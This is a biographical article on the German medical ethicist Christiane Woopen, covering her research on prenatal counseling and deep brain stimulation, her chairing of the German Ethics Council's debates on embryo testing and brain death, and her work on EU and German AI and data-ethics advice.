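# Christiane Woopen: physician, medical ethicist and chair of German and EU ethics bodies

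## From hospital doctor to professor of medical ethics in Cologne

Christiane Woopen (born 1962) is a German physician and medical ethicist. From 2012 to 2016 she chaired the German Ethics Council, which advises the German parliament and government, and from 2017 to 2021 she chaired the European Group on Ethics in Science and New Technologies (EGE), which advises the European Commission. In 2018 and 2019 she was co-spokesperson of the Data Ethics Commission, which advised the German government on data and algorithms. She built her academic career mainly at the University of Cologne and took up a chair at the University of Bonn in October 2021.

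### Medicine and philosophy

Woopen studied medicine in Cologne from 1982 to 1988, according to her official University of Bonn profile, *Prof. Dr. med. Christiane Woopen*. From 1989 to 1991 she worked in the gynecology and obstetrics department of the Evangelical Hospital Weyertal in Cologne, first as an intern and then as an assistant physician. While working there she began studying philosophy, which she continued until 1995, in Bonn and at the distance-learning university in Hagen. She received her medical doctorate from Bonn in 1993. German doctors qualify by state examination, and the "Dr. med." is a separate academic degree awarded for a thesis. That probably explains why some short biographies, including one from the Council of Europe, credit Bonn with her medical degree although she trained in Cologne.

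She left clinical work gradually. Between 1991 and 1994 she freelanced for the Cusanuswerk, a Catholic scholarship foundation, planning and running workshops on medical ethics, and for part of that time she was also a research associate in Bonn's philosophy department. According to the Bonn profile, she worked from 1998 to 2009 at the Institute for Science and Ethics in Bonn, in the department of biomedical ethics under the philosopher Ludger Honnefelder. The University of Cologne's press release *Dr. Woopen in Ethikrat berufen* (2001) instead places her at the Bonn institute from 1994 and at Cologne's Institute for History and Ethics of Medicine from 1998. The two posts may have overlapped.

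Medical ethics in Germany is based mostly in medical faculties, often in an institute shared with the history of medicine. Since 2003 the national licensing rules have required all medical students to take a course in the history, theory and ethics of medicine. "Theory" covers medicine's own concepts, such as what counts as a disease. Researchers in the field come from medicine, philosophy, theology and law, and study questions such as what a patient has to know before consenting to a treatment, or when a doctor may stop one. Woopen sees ethics as broader than rules of conduct. The slides for her lecture *Digitale Transformation und ethische Verantwortung* (Woopen, 2019) open with Aristotle's remark that every action seems to aim at some good, and describe the good, flourishing life as the dimension of ethics.

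Her hospital work led to her first specialty. In a German Research Foundation project, she studied the ethics of preimplantation genetic diagnosis (PGD), the genetic testing of laboratory-created embryos before transfer to the womb, and of tests done even earlier, before fertilization. In 1997 the German Medical Association brought her into a working group on abortion after prenatal diagnosis, and in 1998 into another on PGD. When Chancellor Gerhard Schröder appointed her to the new National Ethics Council in 2001, she was 38 and did not yet have the qualification that normally leads to a German professorship.

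### Counseling after a prenatal diagnosis

The largest study of these years concerned women who learn during pregnancy that their child has a serious illness or disability. Under German law, a woman may end a pregnancy after the twelfth week from conception if continuing it would gravely endanger her physical or mental health and nothing else she could reasonably accept would avert the danger. A woman who wants an abortion in the first three months without such a medical reason has to attend counseling first. The law did not then require counseling for the later, medically justified abortions, and few hospitals offered psychological support.

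Three model projects, in Bonn, Düsseldorf and Essen, tried to fill the gap. Counselors from pregnancy advice centers talked with couples at two university women's hospitals and a specialist practice, in addition to the doctors' own consultations. The counselors were not to steer couples toward either decision, whatever the religious or political background of the agencies that employed them. Woopen and Anke Rohde, a specialist in gynecological psychosomatics in Bonn, evaluated the projects from 2003 to 2005 with money from the federal family ministry. They wanted to know whether couples accepted the counseling, what it did for them, and what a hospital would need to offer it permanently.

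They published the full report as a book in 2007, and *Entwicklungen in der Pränataldiagnostik* (Rohde, Woopen and Gembruch, 2008) summarised it. Of 726 consultations in the study period, 512 entered the study, and 352 women agreed to a two-year follow-up. The women filled in questionnaires at the consultation and six to eight weeks, six months, one year and two years later. The consultation took place in the 21st week of pregnancy on average. About a third of the cases involved a chromosomal disorder such as Down syndrome, and just over a quarter a malformation of the central nervous system. In 71% of cases the woman had an abortion, and 90 women carried the child to term. Most of the rest were pregnant with several fetuses and had the number reduced.

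Two or three days after the counseling session, 91.1% of the women were very satisfied, 82.7% rated it as helpful, and 97.6% would recommend it to others in the same position. They most often said that a neutral place to reflect and the counselor's personal understanding had helped. Some 39% had given little or no thought to a possible disability before the tests. Two-thirds would now advise others to seek counseling before testing, though they had not done so themselves. Only 23 women in the study had come for counseling that early. After two years, half the women still felt that the experience was very present, whether or not they had continued the pregnancy.

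These results are good evidence that couples want such counseling, but weaker evidence that it protects mental health, because Rohde and colleagues reported no comparison group of women who had gone without it and nearly a third of the consultations were not included in the study. They based their warning that a hurried abortion can end in severe depression on patients they had met in practice. They also argued for time between the diagnosis and the decision, since a woman in shock may press her doctor to act at once and regret it later.

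The state of North Rhine-Westphalia went on to fund the counseling by two of the three agencies as a regular service. A 2005 statement to a commission of the Bundestag, the German parliament, had already drawn on the study, and at the start of 2010 an amended law regulated for the first time how doctors must inform and counsel a woman after an abnormal prenatal finding. It would be too much to credit the evaluation with that law, which the family ministry (BMFSFJ) traced to a judgment shared by all parliamentary groups about how doctors had been counseling until then. *Das Schwangerschaftskonfliktgesetz und seine Umsetzung* (Horstkötter, Roth and colleagues, 2012), an article Woopen co-wrote, examined how the law had affected cooperation between prenatal medicine and the counseling centers after two years.

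### Habilitation, professorship and brain stimulation

In January 2005 the Cologne medical faculty awarded Woopen her Habilitation in "Ethics and Theory of Medicine". This German post-doctoral qualification entitles a scholar to teach a subject independently and is a usual route to a professorship, though it does not come with a post. Woopen became professor of ethics and theory of medicine in Cologne in August 2009, and she headed the Ethics Research Unit there until 2021.

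She also joined the faculty's ethics committee in 2006 and became its vice chair in 2010, according to Academia Europaea's *Christiane Woopen*. Such committees review medical studies on people before they start. From 2011 to 2019 she was vice dean for academic development and gender, a period that included her whole term as chair of the German Ethics Council.

Her research had meanwhile turned to deep brain stimulation, in which surgeons implant electrodes that send electric pulses to a chosen spot in the brain. Psychiatrists were trying it on patients with severe mental illness, and by 2012 studies suggested that it was relatively safe. Much less was known about how it affected patients' lives. A symptom scale can show that a patient has fewer compulsions, but it doesn't measure whether their marriage is failing. Woopen and two colleagues therefore asked what researchers would have to measure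 before doctors could honestly advise future patients.

In 2012 they published a framework as their answer, without conducting a new experiment. They recommended that researchers gather information on the whole person, including some specific to the illness and some specific to the operation. Researchers would combine standardized tests with interviews of both the patient and someone close to them. To make the results comparable, they would record them in the codes of the International Classification of Functioning, Disability and Health, a World Health Organization system for describing how people's bodies work, what they can do and what they can take part in. The three also proposed an international group to agree on the outcomes and the coding.

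Nine years after the proposal, *Ethical issues for the further development of psychiatric deep brain stimulation* (Leentjens, Schruers and colleagues, 2021) still classed the treatment as experimental for every psychiatric illness except obsessive-compulsive disorder, and found that the small number of patients still hampered the collection of evidence. Hospitals that each treat a handful of patients can learn little unless they pool their results, which is a good argument for shared coding.

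### ceres

In 2013 Woopen became founding director of the Cologne Center for Ethics, Rights, Economics, and Social Sciences of Health, or ceres. She had initiated the center, a university institution supported by the rectorate and five of the six faculties. ceres' list *Medical Faculty* shows that these were medicine, human sciences, law, arts and humanities, and management, economics and social sciences; the sixth, mathematics and natural sciences, was not involved. The fields listed range from psychiatry and constitutional law to medieval history. More than 300 people attended the formal opening in September 2014, according to ceres' *Festive Inauguration*. The theme was justice over the course of a long life, with talks on pensions, age limits in law and work in old age.

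The center's two special fields at that point were aging and demographic change, and "health literacy in complex environments", according to ceres' program for the opening, *Gerechtigkeit im Lebensverlauf* (2014). Health literacy is the ability to find, understand, judge and use health information. Researchers had first treated it as a skill that patients have or lack. Later work assigned part of the responsibility to hospitals and health systems, which can make themselves easier or harder to understand.

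Baumeister, Chakraverty and colleagues (2021), with Woopen as last author, took up that second view in a ceres study, *The system has to be health literate, too*. They asked what doctors, nurses and therapists find difficult when they treat patients with a migrant background, and what they do about it. Between January 2018 and March 2019, the team held five two-hour group discussions in Cologne with 31 health professionals, 16 of whom had a migrant background. Two researchers coded the transcripts independently, and a third helped settle disagreements.

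The participants saw little difference between the descendants of immigrants and other Germans, so the findings mostly concern first-generation migrants who speak little German. Lack of time and economic pressure were obstacles in every kind of practice. One doctor described a pregnant refugee who had borne four children at home and did not know that free check-ups existed; the counseling service in her hostel went unused. Some professionals reported ordering examinations they thought unnecessary to win back a patient's trust. Those with a migrant background found that patients trusted them more readily, but colleagues also asked them to interpret, which they felt as a heavy responsibility. Baumeister and colleagues recommended more money for interpreters, working time for staff who interpret, and a more diverse workforce. The evidence comes only from professionals in one city, so the study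 could report what patients distrusted, and why, only as those professionals understood it.

Woopen's group also worked on predicting illness. This raises a similar difficulty to prenatal diagnosis, because a test can reveal a disease that doctors cannot cure. In 2021 she and colleagues published on the psychosocial, ethical and legal issues in estimating Alzheimer's risk from biological markers in people with mild cognitive impairment. The work has continued since she left Cologne. *Dementia risk estimation in persons at risk and the predictive turn* (Gerards, Baumeister and colleagues, 2025) sets out the protocol for a further study with partners in Geneva and Barcelona.

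The third field, "health and society in a digital age", came later, and ceres seems to have built it up gradually. In the winter of 2017/18 it held a public lecture series. In ceres' program for the series, *Die programmierte Gesundheit* (2017), Woopen asked what role remained for the doctor, whether digital medicine could meet the high expectations, and how to protect patients' privacy and Germany's solidarity-based health insurance. Over nine evenings, speakers covered electronic patient records, insurers' health programs, fitness trackers and, at the end, algorithms in medicine, with an IBM researcher speaking on "Dr. Watson". In a 2018 article, Woopen and her ceres colleagues Friele and Schmitz-Luhn listed failures that digital records seemed able to prevent, among them duplicate examinations, missing test results and avoidable drug interactions.

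ceres also convened an expert group on digital transformation. According to ceres' *Digital Transformation*, it brought scholars such as Luciano Floridi, then professor of the philosophy of information at Oxford, together with people from business, including a vice president of Deutsche Telekom's research laboratories and the head of a biotechnology investment company. Some members therefore had a commercial interest in the technologies under discussion. ceres wanted them there for their practical experience. The center put out two studies in the new field, one on algorithms in health care and one on digital self-determination, which ceres' *Health and Society in a Digital Age* offered for free download while still describing the area as "emerging".

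By August 2019 it was an established third field in the biography of Woopen published by Academia Europaea, a European academy of scholars. That biography and others from those years describe her as currently running ceres, but she gave up the post in 2021 when she went to Bonn.

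## Chair of the German Ethics Council, 2012–2016

Chancellor Schröder appointed Woopen to the National Ethics Council in 2001. He chose its members without parliament's involvement. The council had up to 25 members, who served four-year terms, and its job was to advise politicians on the life sciences and give the public a forum for debating them. Parliament ran its own commissions of inquiry on bioethics until 2005. After a heated dispute over the council's future, the Bundestag passed the Ethics Council Act of 16 July 2007, and the German Ethics Council replaced the National Ethics Council in 2008.

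### How the council works

The new council has 26 members from medicine, the natural sciences, theology, philosophy, law and other fields. According to an information sheet by the council (Deutscher Ethikrat, 2024), the Bundestag and the federal government each propose half of the members, and the president of the Bundestag appoints them for four years. Members can serve at most two terms and cannot sit in a federal or state parliament or government.

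The council chooses most of its subjects itself, though the Bundestag or the government can also commission work. It began the inquiry into PGD on its own initiative. In November 2009 the members put reproductive medicine on their program for the following year (German Ethics Council, 2010). Two of them presented papers on it in July 2010, a working group took it up, and the full council then decided to prepare an Opinion on PGD in particular. An Opinion is a formal published report with recommendations, and members who can't agree set out their opposing positions in it.

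At the council's first meeting, on 11 April 2008, the members elected Edzard Schmidt-Jortzig, a law professor and former justice minister, as chair. Woopen and the Catholic theologian Eberhard Schockenhoff became vice chairs (Deutscher Ethikrat, 2008). In *Neuer Mix mit wenig überraschenden Zutaten*, an article for a network critical of genetic engineering, Baureithel took the election of a lawyer from the liberal Free Democrats as a clear sign that most members favored research interests. The two governing parties had filled 23 of the 26 seats, and half the members came from the previous council, which already had a reputation for favoring those interests. Baureithel also criticized the absence of members with practical experience of caring for the old, the disabled and the dying, and of anyone from a non-Christian religion.

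The complaint about who was missing from the council was better founded than the prediction about how it would lean. On PGD, the new council was more cautious than its predecessor. Nearly two-thirds of the National Ethics Council had supported the procedure in 2003, while only half the new council supported it in 2011, and under stricter limits.

Woopen became chair on 26 April 2012, at the first meeting of the council's second term. Thirteen of the 26 members were new, including a member of the Central Council of Jews in Germany. The council set up a working group on brain death the same day, according to the German Ethics Council (2012).

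### Testing embryos before pregnancy

The legal status of PGD in Germany was unclear until 2010, when a federal court ruled that a doctor who had used it had committed no offense. Many conservative politicians, including Chancellor Angela Merkel, then called for a ban. The council published its Opinion on 8 March 2011, a week before the Bundestag was due to debate the matter, with two opposing proposals for a law. Thirteen members favored limited permission, eleven wanted a ban and one took a separate position, according to DW's *Embryo screening* (2011).

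While still vice chair, Woopen presented to the press the case for allowing preimplantation genetic diagnosis (PGD) within limits. In *Votum für eine begrenzte Zulassung der Präimplantationsdiagnostik* (Woopen, 2011), she listed six principles. The first is that couples who know they could pass on a serious illness should still have a way to have a child of their own. The second is that the law has to weigh the mother's rights against the embryo's and cannot simply override hers. The third and fourth are that the use of PGD should have limits and that those limits can work in practice. The fifth is that couples who choose the test are not discriminating against disabled people. The sixth is that limited permission fits the way German law protects unborn life elsewhere, which a ban would contradict.

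Much of the case rested on what happens without the test. A couple at risk could give up on having their own child, or start a pregnancy and wait for the prenatal diagnosis. If the fetus was affected, the woman could have a medically justified abortion at any time until birth. Woopen called this a pregnancy "on trial", a situation she knew from her earlier research on counseling.

The thirteen therefore tied PGD to the rules for medically justified abortions. Doctors could use it if a parent demonstrably carried a trait that would cause a serious illness, and if finding that illness during pregnancy would justify an abortion to protect the woman's health. They could also use it in certain cases where the embryo could never live outside the womb. The group wanted no list of qualifying diseases, because the criterion was the danger to the woman. It wanted the law to prohibit choosing a child's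 sex without a medical reason, creating "savior siblings" as tissue donors, general screening, and tests for diseases that appear late in life. Specialists in genetics, reproductive medicine and counseling would assess each case with a representative of the state medical chamber, and only a few certified centers would carry out the test.

Her last principle is the most open to attack. German law does not protect a naturally conceived embryo before it implants in the womb. Abortion after counseling in the first three months is formally unlawful but in effect freely available, and the rules tighten after that. Woopen argued that protection therefore grows as the pregnancy advances, and that it would be highly contradictory to protect an embryo in the laboratory more than a far more developed fetus.

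This described the law correctly, but it doesn't follow that the fetus has less value under the law. A fetus is inside a woman's body, and the state can protect it against her will only by forcing her to stay pregnant. Nobody has to carry an embryo in a dish, so a legislature could consistently protect it more strictly. The better version of the argument is that if doctors refuse the test now, the same woman may face the same diagnosis in her fifth month, when an abortion is much harder on her and the fetus is much further developed. This is persuasive in the case of couples who would have the abortion, but less so for those who would otherwise remain childless. It also overlooks that PGD lets people choose among several embryos created for the purpose, while prenatal diagnosis concerns a child who is already on the way.

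The opponents concentrated on that choice. Wolfgang Huber, a Protestant bishop on the council, objected to discarding a human life because of unwanted traits, DW reported, and the Catholic bishop Anton Losinger held that an embryo is a human being from the moment egg and sperm unite. For someone who believes this, the comparison with abortion law proves little, since a gap in the protection of one embryo does not justify creating another. The eleven members who wanted a ban thought the couples' distress called for better counseling and support, and for a search for other procedures that might help, according to the summary in the German Ethics Council's *Preimplantation genetic diagnosis* (2011).

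The Bundestag considered three bills, one for a ban and two for limited permission. On 7 July 2011 it voted by 326 to 260, with eight abstentions, to allow PGD under strict conditions. An expert has to certify that there is a high risk of a serious genetic disorder or that a miscarriage or stillbirth is likely, and an ethics commission decides on each couple's case (Moulson, 2011, *German parliament OKs genetic embryo tests*, Associated Press). The result was close to what the thirteen had proposed. The main difference was that the ethics commission, rather than the specialists treating the couple, would make the final decision.

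It's hard to say how much the Opinion contributed to this, because the court ruling had forced parliament to act and the rival bills were ready when the Opinion came out. But members of the Bundestag did use it. The German Ethics Council noted that more than forty of them came to an evening with the council on 23 March 2011, and the Bundestag's president praised the Opinion as a source of all the relevant information. The Opinion contained two recommendations, so members who wanted one had to choose between them. The council had divided in nearly the same proportion as parliament later did.

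In November 2012, the council, now chaired by Woopen, criticized the government's draft order implementing the law. The draft left open how many centers and ethics commissions there would be and set no uniform national criteria, according to the DRZE's *Opinion of the Ethics Council on the PGD regulation*. Uniform national rules had been one of the thirteen's demands.

### Brain death and the dead donor rule

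In March 2012, more than 400 people came to a council forum on whether brain death is the end of human life. Brain death is the permanent loss of all functions of the brain, including the brain stem, while machines keep the patient breathing, the heart beating and the skin warm. German law allows doctors to remove organs only after they have established this condition, and it treats the patients as dead. That satisfies the dead donor rule, under which doctors may take vital organs only from a person found to be dead.

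The council published its Opinion on organ donation on 24 February 2015, after irregularities in the allocation of organs had become public. *Brain Death and Decisions Regarding Organ Donation* reports that the number of organs transplanted from deceased donors fell from 4,323 in 2010 to 3,169 in 2014. In 2013, 965 people died on the waiting list.

In her speech opening the press conference, *Pressekonferenz zur Veröffentlichung der Stellungnahme „Hirntod und Entscheidung zur Organspende“* (Woopen, 2015), Woopen separated four questions that people often confuse. The first was what death is. The members largely agreed that nobody who can still perceive, feel, think or decide is dead, but that permanently losing those abilities is not enough, because death also concerns the body as a living whole. The second was which criteria show that a person has died, and the council was divided on whether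 brain death does. The third was which tests prove that the criteria have been met, the only question she left to science and medicine. The fourth was whether brain death is a suitable condition for removing organs, regardless of what it means for the definition of death. All the members agreed that it is, provided there is consent.

The list of members after the recommendations shows 18 in the majority and seven, including Woopen, in the minority. Peter Radtke, a writer and actor on the council, is listed under neither. The division did not follow religious lines. Losinger, the Catholic bishop, was in the majority, while the two Protestant theologians, Peter Dabrock and Bishop Martin Hein, sided with Woopen, as did three law professors and another medical ethicist.

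The criminal lawyer Reinhard Merkel spoke for the majority. In *Position A*, Merkel (2015) admitted that nobody can strictly prove at what point in a body's gradual decay death occurs, so people have to draw the line somewhere, and for good reasons. He drew it at the complete failure of the brain, because the brain is the source of the body's ability to organize itself. He argued that machines can then keep the other organs interacting for a time, but the organism no longer does this on its own. Mental life has also ended, so both the bodily and the mental half of the human being are gone.

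Wolfram Höfling, a constitutional lawyer who had led the working group, answered for the minority. In *Position B* (Höfling, 2015), he described life as the result of many parts interacting, with no single organ controlling the rest. A ventilated patient whose brain has failed can still heal wounds and fight infections. In rare cases, children in this condition have grown and reached sexual maturity, and pregnant women have carried babies successfully. Spontaneous breathing does stop, but Höfling saw no reason to rank it above other vital functions, such as the heart's ability to generate its own beat.

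The minority had the stronger argument about the body, since it is difficult to call an organism that can sustain a pregnancy a mere collection of parts. But if these patients are alive, removing their hearts kills them, so the minority had to give up the dead donor rule. They defended this on the grounds that the patient feels nothing, that treatment no longer serves any medical purpose and would stop anyway, and that the patient has chosen to help others before it does. They thought it would be wrong to call that a killing in the sense of a reprehensible violation.

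Merkel replied that narrowing the meaning of "killing" solves nothing, because German law forbids killing one person for the benefit of others, even if that person agrees. Children were the hardest case. A small child can't consent, and parents are not allowed to agree to an operation that ends their child's life, so transplants between young children would have to stop. The minority relied on parents' constitutional rights in these cases, and also accepted a patient's presumed wishes as enough. Both arguments are hard to reconcile with a position based on self-determination. Höfling conceded that giving up the rule raises further difficult questions.

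Woopen did not argue for her own side at the press conference, but she explained her views more fully in a 2015 interview with the Rheinisches Ärzteblatt, a journal for doctors in the Rhineland. She said brain death was "in any case the end of personal life", but that it was disputed whether it ended human life in the full sense. She was convinced that a brain-dead person cannot suffer. She saw no moral duty to donate organs, and rejected reserving transplants for people who are willing to be donors themselves. She thought public information should help people reach their own decision, and that a campaign to raise the number of donors would be advertising.

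When a patient is expected to become brain-dead, doctors sometimes continue treatment only to preserve the organs. In the same Opinion, the council called for a law on who may agree to this when the patient's wishes are unknown. Three members dissented, arguing that intensive care always serves the patient until death is established. The council also found considerable gaps in the leaflets that health insurers and a federal agency had sent to the public.

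DocCheck, a website for health professionals, wrote that if the council had hoped to calm people's doubts and strengthen trust in transplantation, it had thoroughly failed, because its disagreement fed patients' fears. The charge is serious because a patient can die if a frightened donor refuses. But DocCheck offered no evidence that the Opinion had changed anyone's mind, and the fall in transplants had begun years earlier. The same article reported that the health minister and the medical societies for neurology, neurosurgery and neurological intensive care had welcomed the Opinion.

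Woopen answered that trust depends on openness. She told the press that the debate aimed to build confidence that people would treat one another's deepest convictions openly and with respect, not necessarily to reach consensus. The crowded forum had shown that many people already doubted that brain-dead patients are dead, and they would have had little reason to trust a council that hid the same doubts among its own members. They could also rely on the unanimous recommendation, because the council held that a donor's consent is valid whether or not the donor believes that brain death is death. The Deutscher Ethikrat (2026) still referred to the Opinion in a March 2026 briefing on organ donation for members of parliament.

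In April 2016 she defended divided Opinions more generally in *Zur auslaufende Amtsperiode des Ethikrates* (Woopen, 2016). She pointed out that the Ethics Council Act requires members to represent different ethical approaches and a range of opinions, and argued that unanimity about the embryo would only mean they had been chosen one-sidedly. She also thought it useful to identify whether people disagree over their view of the world, the kind of act they are judging, or how to weigh conflicting rights. She gave brain death as an example of how members who differ on fundamentals can still agree on what to do. Members could not reach such agreement on PGD, so parliament had to work with two sets of arguments.

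### What counts as success

In December 2015 *Ärztin*, the magazine of the German association of women doctors, asked Woopen how she measured the council's success (*Ethik in der Medizin*, 2015). She said the council was already very successful by a low standard, since Bundestag committees discussed every Opinion. A higher standard was whether recommendations became law, and she had several examples. She also counted media coverage, use in schools, and conversations over dinner, which she admitted nobody could measure.

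Her first example was confidential birth, which lets a woman give birth with medical care without revealing her identity to those around her. In 2009 the council had proposed a confidential way of giving up a child and recommended closing the "baby hatches" where parents can leave a newborn anonymously. Politicians criticized this strongly at first, but in 2013 parliament passed a law on confidential births that, in her account, largely followed the council's advice.

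In August 2012, during a public dispute over whether parents may have healthy boys circumcised, the council held a public session and recommended minimum legal standards the same day, faster than it had ever taken a position. Its members disagreed deeply about circumcision but agreed unanimously on the standards. Woopen said the law that the Bundestag passed three months later included them.

Her example of civil status is less convincing. Klöppel's *Geschlechtergrenzen geöffnet?* describes how the council proposed a third option in February 2012, before she became chair, for intersex people, whose bodies do not fit the categories of male or female. The amended Civil Status Act of 2013 instead required registrars to leave the entry for sex blank if a newborn could not be assigned to either category. Germany introduced a third option only in 2018, after a ruling by the Constitutional Court.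 Woopen did say that the laws differed from the advice "in detail", but the lack of a third option was a much larger difference than that.

Woopen also spoke openly about the council's failures. In 2014, when parliament was already well into its debate on assisted suicide, the council urged it to pay more attention to preventing suicide. She regretted that politicians did not take this up. She also hoped they might still act on some of the council's advice on genetic testing. Even where a law resembled the council's advice, parliament might have passed it without the council.

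### The Berlin summit and the handover

The last large event of her term was the biennial Global Summit of National Ethics and Bioethics Committees, which the council hosted in Berlin from 16 to 18 March 2016. Woopen presided, after two years of preparing the summit with the World Health Organization (WHO), UNESCO and a committee from all WHO regions. The agenda included genome editing, big data, epidemics and the law. About 200 representatives from nearly 100 countries attended, according to the German Ethics Council's *Global Summit of National Ethics Committees in Berlin* (2016), but WHO's *Eleventh Global Summit. Berlin, 16-18 March 2016* (2016) gives 125 participants and 83 countries. The German research ministry paid the travel costs of 19 representatives of poorer countries.

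In her opening speech, *Global Health* (Woopen, 2016), she applied her view of the German council to the whole world. She argued that ethics committees give people a place to reason about values without pressure from power politics, and make room for moral disagreement within limits that apply to everyone. "Universality does not mean uniformity," she told the delegates. People everywhere share some basic rules, such as "do not kill", but differ over how to apply them. Her own council had just disagreed over how to apply that rule to brain-dead donors. She did not think a view deserves respect just because a culture or religion supports it. For example, she thought nothing could justify denying women an education or exploiting vulnerable people in medical research for profit.

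Woopen had by then served the two terms the law allows. At her final press conference, on 5 April 2016, she said she had loved the work, which had taken up 15 years, counting the National Ethics Council. On 28 April the new council, which had 14 first-time members, elected Peter Dabrock to succeed her (German Ethics Council, 2016). Dabrock had been one of her vice chairs and had voted with her on brain death. Her council had completed six full Opinions and left one, on big data and health, unfinished.

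## Advising Brussels and Berlin on AI and data, 2017–2021

In 2017, the year after she left the German Ethics Council, Woopen became chair of the European Group on Ethics (EGE). Since 1991 the group has independently advised the president of the European Commission, the EU's executive, which also drafts EU laws. The group writes Opinions on ethical questions in science and technology that relate to EU legislation or policy, according to TU Delft's *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*. Under Woopen it had 15 members, including vice-chairs Herman Nys and Siobhán O'Sullivan.

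From July 2018 she also led the Data Ethics Commission in Berlin with the lawyer Christiane Wendehorst. Woopen was the only person on both bodies. Unlike the divided German Ethics Council, both presented their advice on AI as a common position. Their texts show what Woopen was prepared to support, but not which parts she wrote or argued for.

### The 2018 statement on AI

The European Group on Ethics in Science and New Technologies adopted its *Statement on Artificial Intelligence, Robotics and 'Autonomous' Systems* on 9 March 2018. The philosopher Jeroen van den Hoven was the statement's rapporteur. It dealt with self-driving cars, weapons, trading software and call-center bots, all of which people had begun to call "autonomous" because they work without direct human control.

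The group kept that word in quotation marks throughout. In philosophy, autonomy is a person's capacity to choose their own rules and goals, which involves self-awareness and acting for reasons. The members held that only human beings have it, so applying the word to a machine is "somewhat of a misnomer". They concluded that a machine can't have the moral standing of a person or take over anyone's moral responsibility. People must be able to intervene in decisions about people, they added, and it would be unethical to manage human beings like objects in a factory.

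This last conclusion depends mainly on responsibility, because it doesn't follow from the definition alone. A lottery isn't autonomous either, yet many people accept one as a fair way to allocate school places because somebody chose it and can answer for that choice. The members understood responsibility broadly, to include explaining what happened, paying for damage, accepting blame and fulfilling the duties of one's role.

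To keep people responsible, the group relied on "meaningful human control", the principle that humans, rather than computers, ultimately stay in control. It came from the debate on weapons that select and attack targets without human involvement. The members pointed out that the software in such weapons differs little from civilian software, but admitted that people still had to work out what meaningful control would involve. They also asked whether humans might become moral "crumple zones", placed in a system only to absorb the blame when it fails. An employee who must approve a machine's results without time to check them is in that position.

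The group thought the debate on self-driving cars focused too much on trolley problems, thought experiments about whom to sacrifice in an unavoidable accident. It wanted people to look at the design decisions that led to the accident, and to ask who should weigh conflicting values and how.

It then proposed nine principles, based on the EU treaties and the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights:

- human dignity
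- autonomy
- responsibility
- justice, equity and solidarity
- democracy
- the rule of law and accountability
- security, safety, and bodily and mental integrity
- data protection and privacy
- sustainability

The list itself was largely uncontroversial, but some of the explanations were more specific. Under dignity, the group called for legal limits on leading people to believe they are dealing with a human when they are dealing with a machine. Under privacy, it mentioned a possible new right to meaningful human contact and another not to be "profiled, measured, analysed, coached or nudged". Under solidarity, it warned that detailed data on individuals could weaken shared systems such as health insurance. Woopen herself had raised the same concern a few months earlier in the program for the ceres lecture series.

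The members did not say which principle should take priority when two conflict, although they had criticized the debate on cars for neglecting that question. A company following the list would have had to decide those cases itself.

The group asked the Commission to find out whether existing laws could deal with these problems or whether the EU needed new ones. It also called for a process leading to an internationally recognized ethical and legal framework. It feared that a lack of common rules would lead to "ethics shopping", in which developers move to regions with lower standards.

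The Commission took up the statement almost at once. It said in an announcement reposted by Wired-Gov that a new expert group would draft AI ethics guidelines by the end of the year, "building on the recent statement" and on a wide consultation. The Delft Design for Values Institute's *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2018) called the statement the cornerstone of the guidelines, but van den Hoven was the institute's scientific director. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence and Robotics* described the statement as a "promising outline" in a young field without authoritative overviews.

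In March 2021 the EGE published an Opinion on genome editing (the targeted alteration of genes) in people, animals and plants. The members rejected the idea that a use becomes acceptable as soon as it is safe enough, because this reduces ethics to a question of safety. They called for a broad public debate.

### The Data Ethics Commission

The German government set up the commission on 18 July 2018 and gave it one year to produce ethical guidelines and specific recommendations, according to the Data Ethics Commission (2019). Besides Woopen and Wendehorst, a professor of civil law in Vienna, its 16 members included the federal data protection commissioner Ulrich Kelber, the president of the Federation of German Industries, the head of the national consumer federation, several computer scientists and an adviser from the European Commission's justice department.

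They met for at least two days every month. Marit Hansen, a member and Schleswig-Holstein's data protection commissioner, wrote in FIfF-Kommunikation (2020) that the same terms could mean quite different things in different disciplines. A group needs time at the start to get used to this, and the one-year deadline made that difficult.

The commission presented its Opinion on 23 October 2019. It ran to 240 pages, according to the Science Media Center's *Abschlussbericht der Datenethikkommission*, and contained 75 recommendations, the first 35 on data and the other 40 on algorithmic systems. The members separated the two because an algorithmic system can harm people even if it uses no data about them.

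The commission rejected the idea that anyone should own data the way they own a car. Several parties often help to create the same data, such as a device's owner and the company that runs it. The commission wanted each party to have limited rights, such as the right to have a harmful use stopped, to correct errors or to get access to the data. Only in rare cases would a party be entitled to a share of the profits. The strength of each right would depend on the party's contribution, the interests on both sides, the public interest and the balance of power between the parties.

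Some of the recommendations were close to Woopen's own research. The commission wanted Germany to introduce electronic health records quickly and involve patients in the process. It also suggested clarifying that people can use a living will to decide what happens to their data if they develop dementia and can no longer consent.

### Five levels of criticality

The government had asked about artificial intelligence, but the commission chose the broader term "algorithmic system". It regarded AI as one variant of such systems, since simpler software raises many of the same questions. It also considered the software's wider setting, including the people who develop and use it.

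The law would regulate a system according to its criticality, which combines the severity and likelihood of possible harm. Severity depends on the rights at stake, the number of people affected and the damage to society as a whole. Likelihood depends partly on the system's role in the decision and on whether anyone can reverse the effects. It can also matter whether the operator is a public authority or a company with great market power.

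The Data Ethics Commission distinguished five levels, and the duties accumulate from one level to the next:

| Level | Potential for harm | Possible measures |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | None or negligible | Only the general quality rules that apply to any product |
| 2 | Some | Labeling, a published risk assessment, information for regulators and the people affected, checks after the system is in use |
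| 3 | Regular or significant | In addition, official approval before use |
| 4 | Serious | In addition, publication of the factors, their weights, the data and the decision model; possibly a live connection for constant supervision |
| 5 | Untenable | A complete or partial ban |

The Opinion's example for level 1 is the algorithm in a drinks machine. An online shop that adjusts its prices to supply and demand, without personalizing them, only just reaches level 2, because such pricing can hide discrimination. The shop would have to tell customers that an algorithm was involved and publish an assessment of the risks, including bias and error rates. The commission expressly left personalized prices out of this example, which suggests that it considered them riskier.

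The commission used a bank's credit check to explain liability, and the same example shows how its criteria would apply at higher levels. If an employee considers the computer's score along with other documents, the commission calls the result an algorithm-based decision. If the score leaves the employee little real choice, the decision is algorithm-driven, and if the computer rejects the customer automatically, it is algorithm-determined. The potential for harm tends to grow from the first type to the third, and a family wrongly refused a loan can lose its home. At level 3, the bank might need approval before using the system. At level 4, it might also have to publish how much each factor counts and let the regulator monitor the system while it runs. If no safeguards could make the harm tolerable, the law would prohibit the system in whole or in part.

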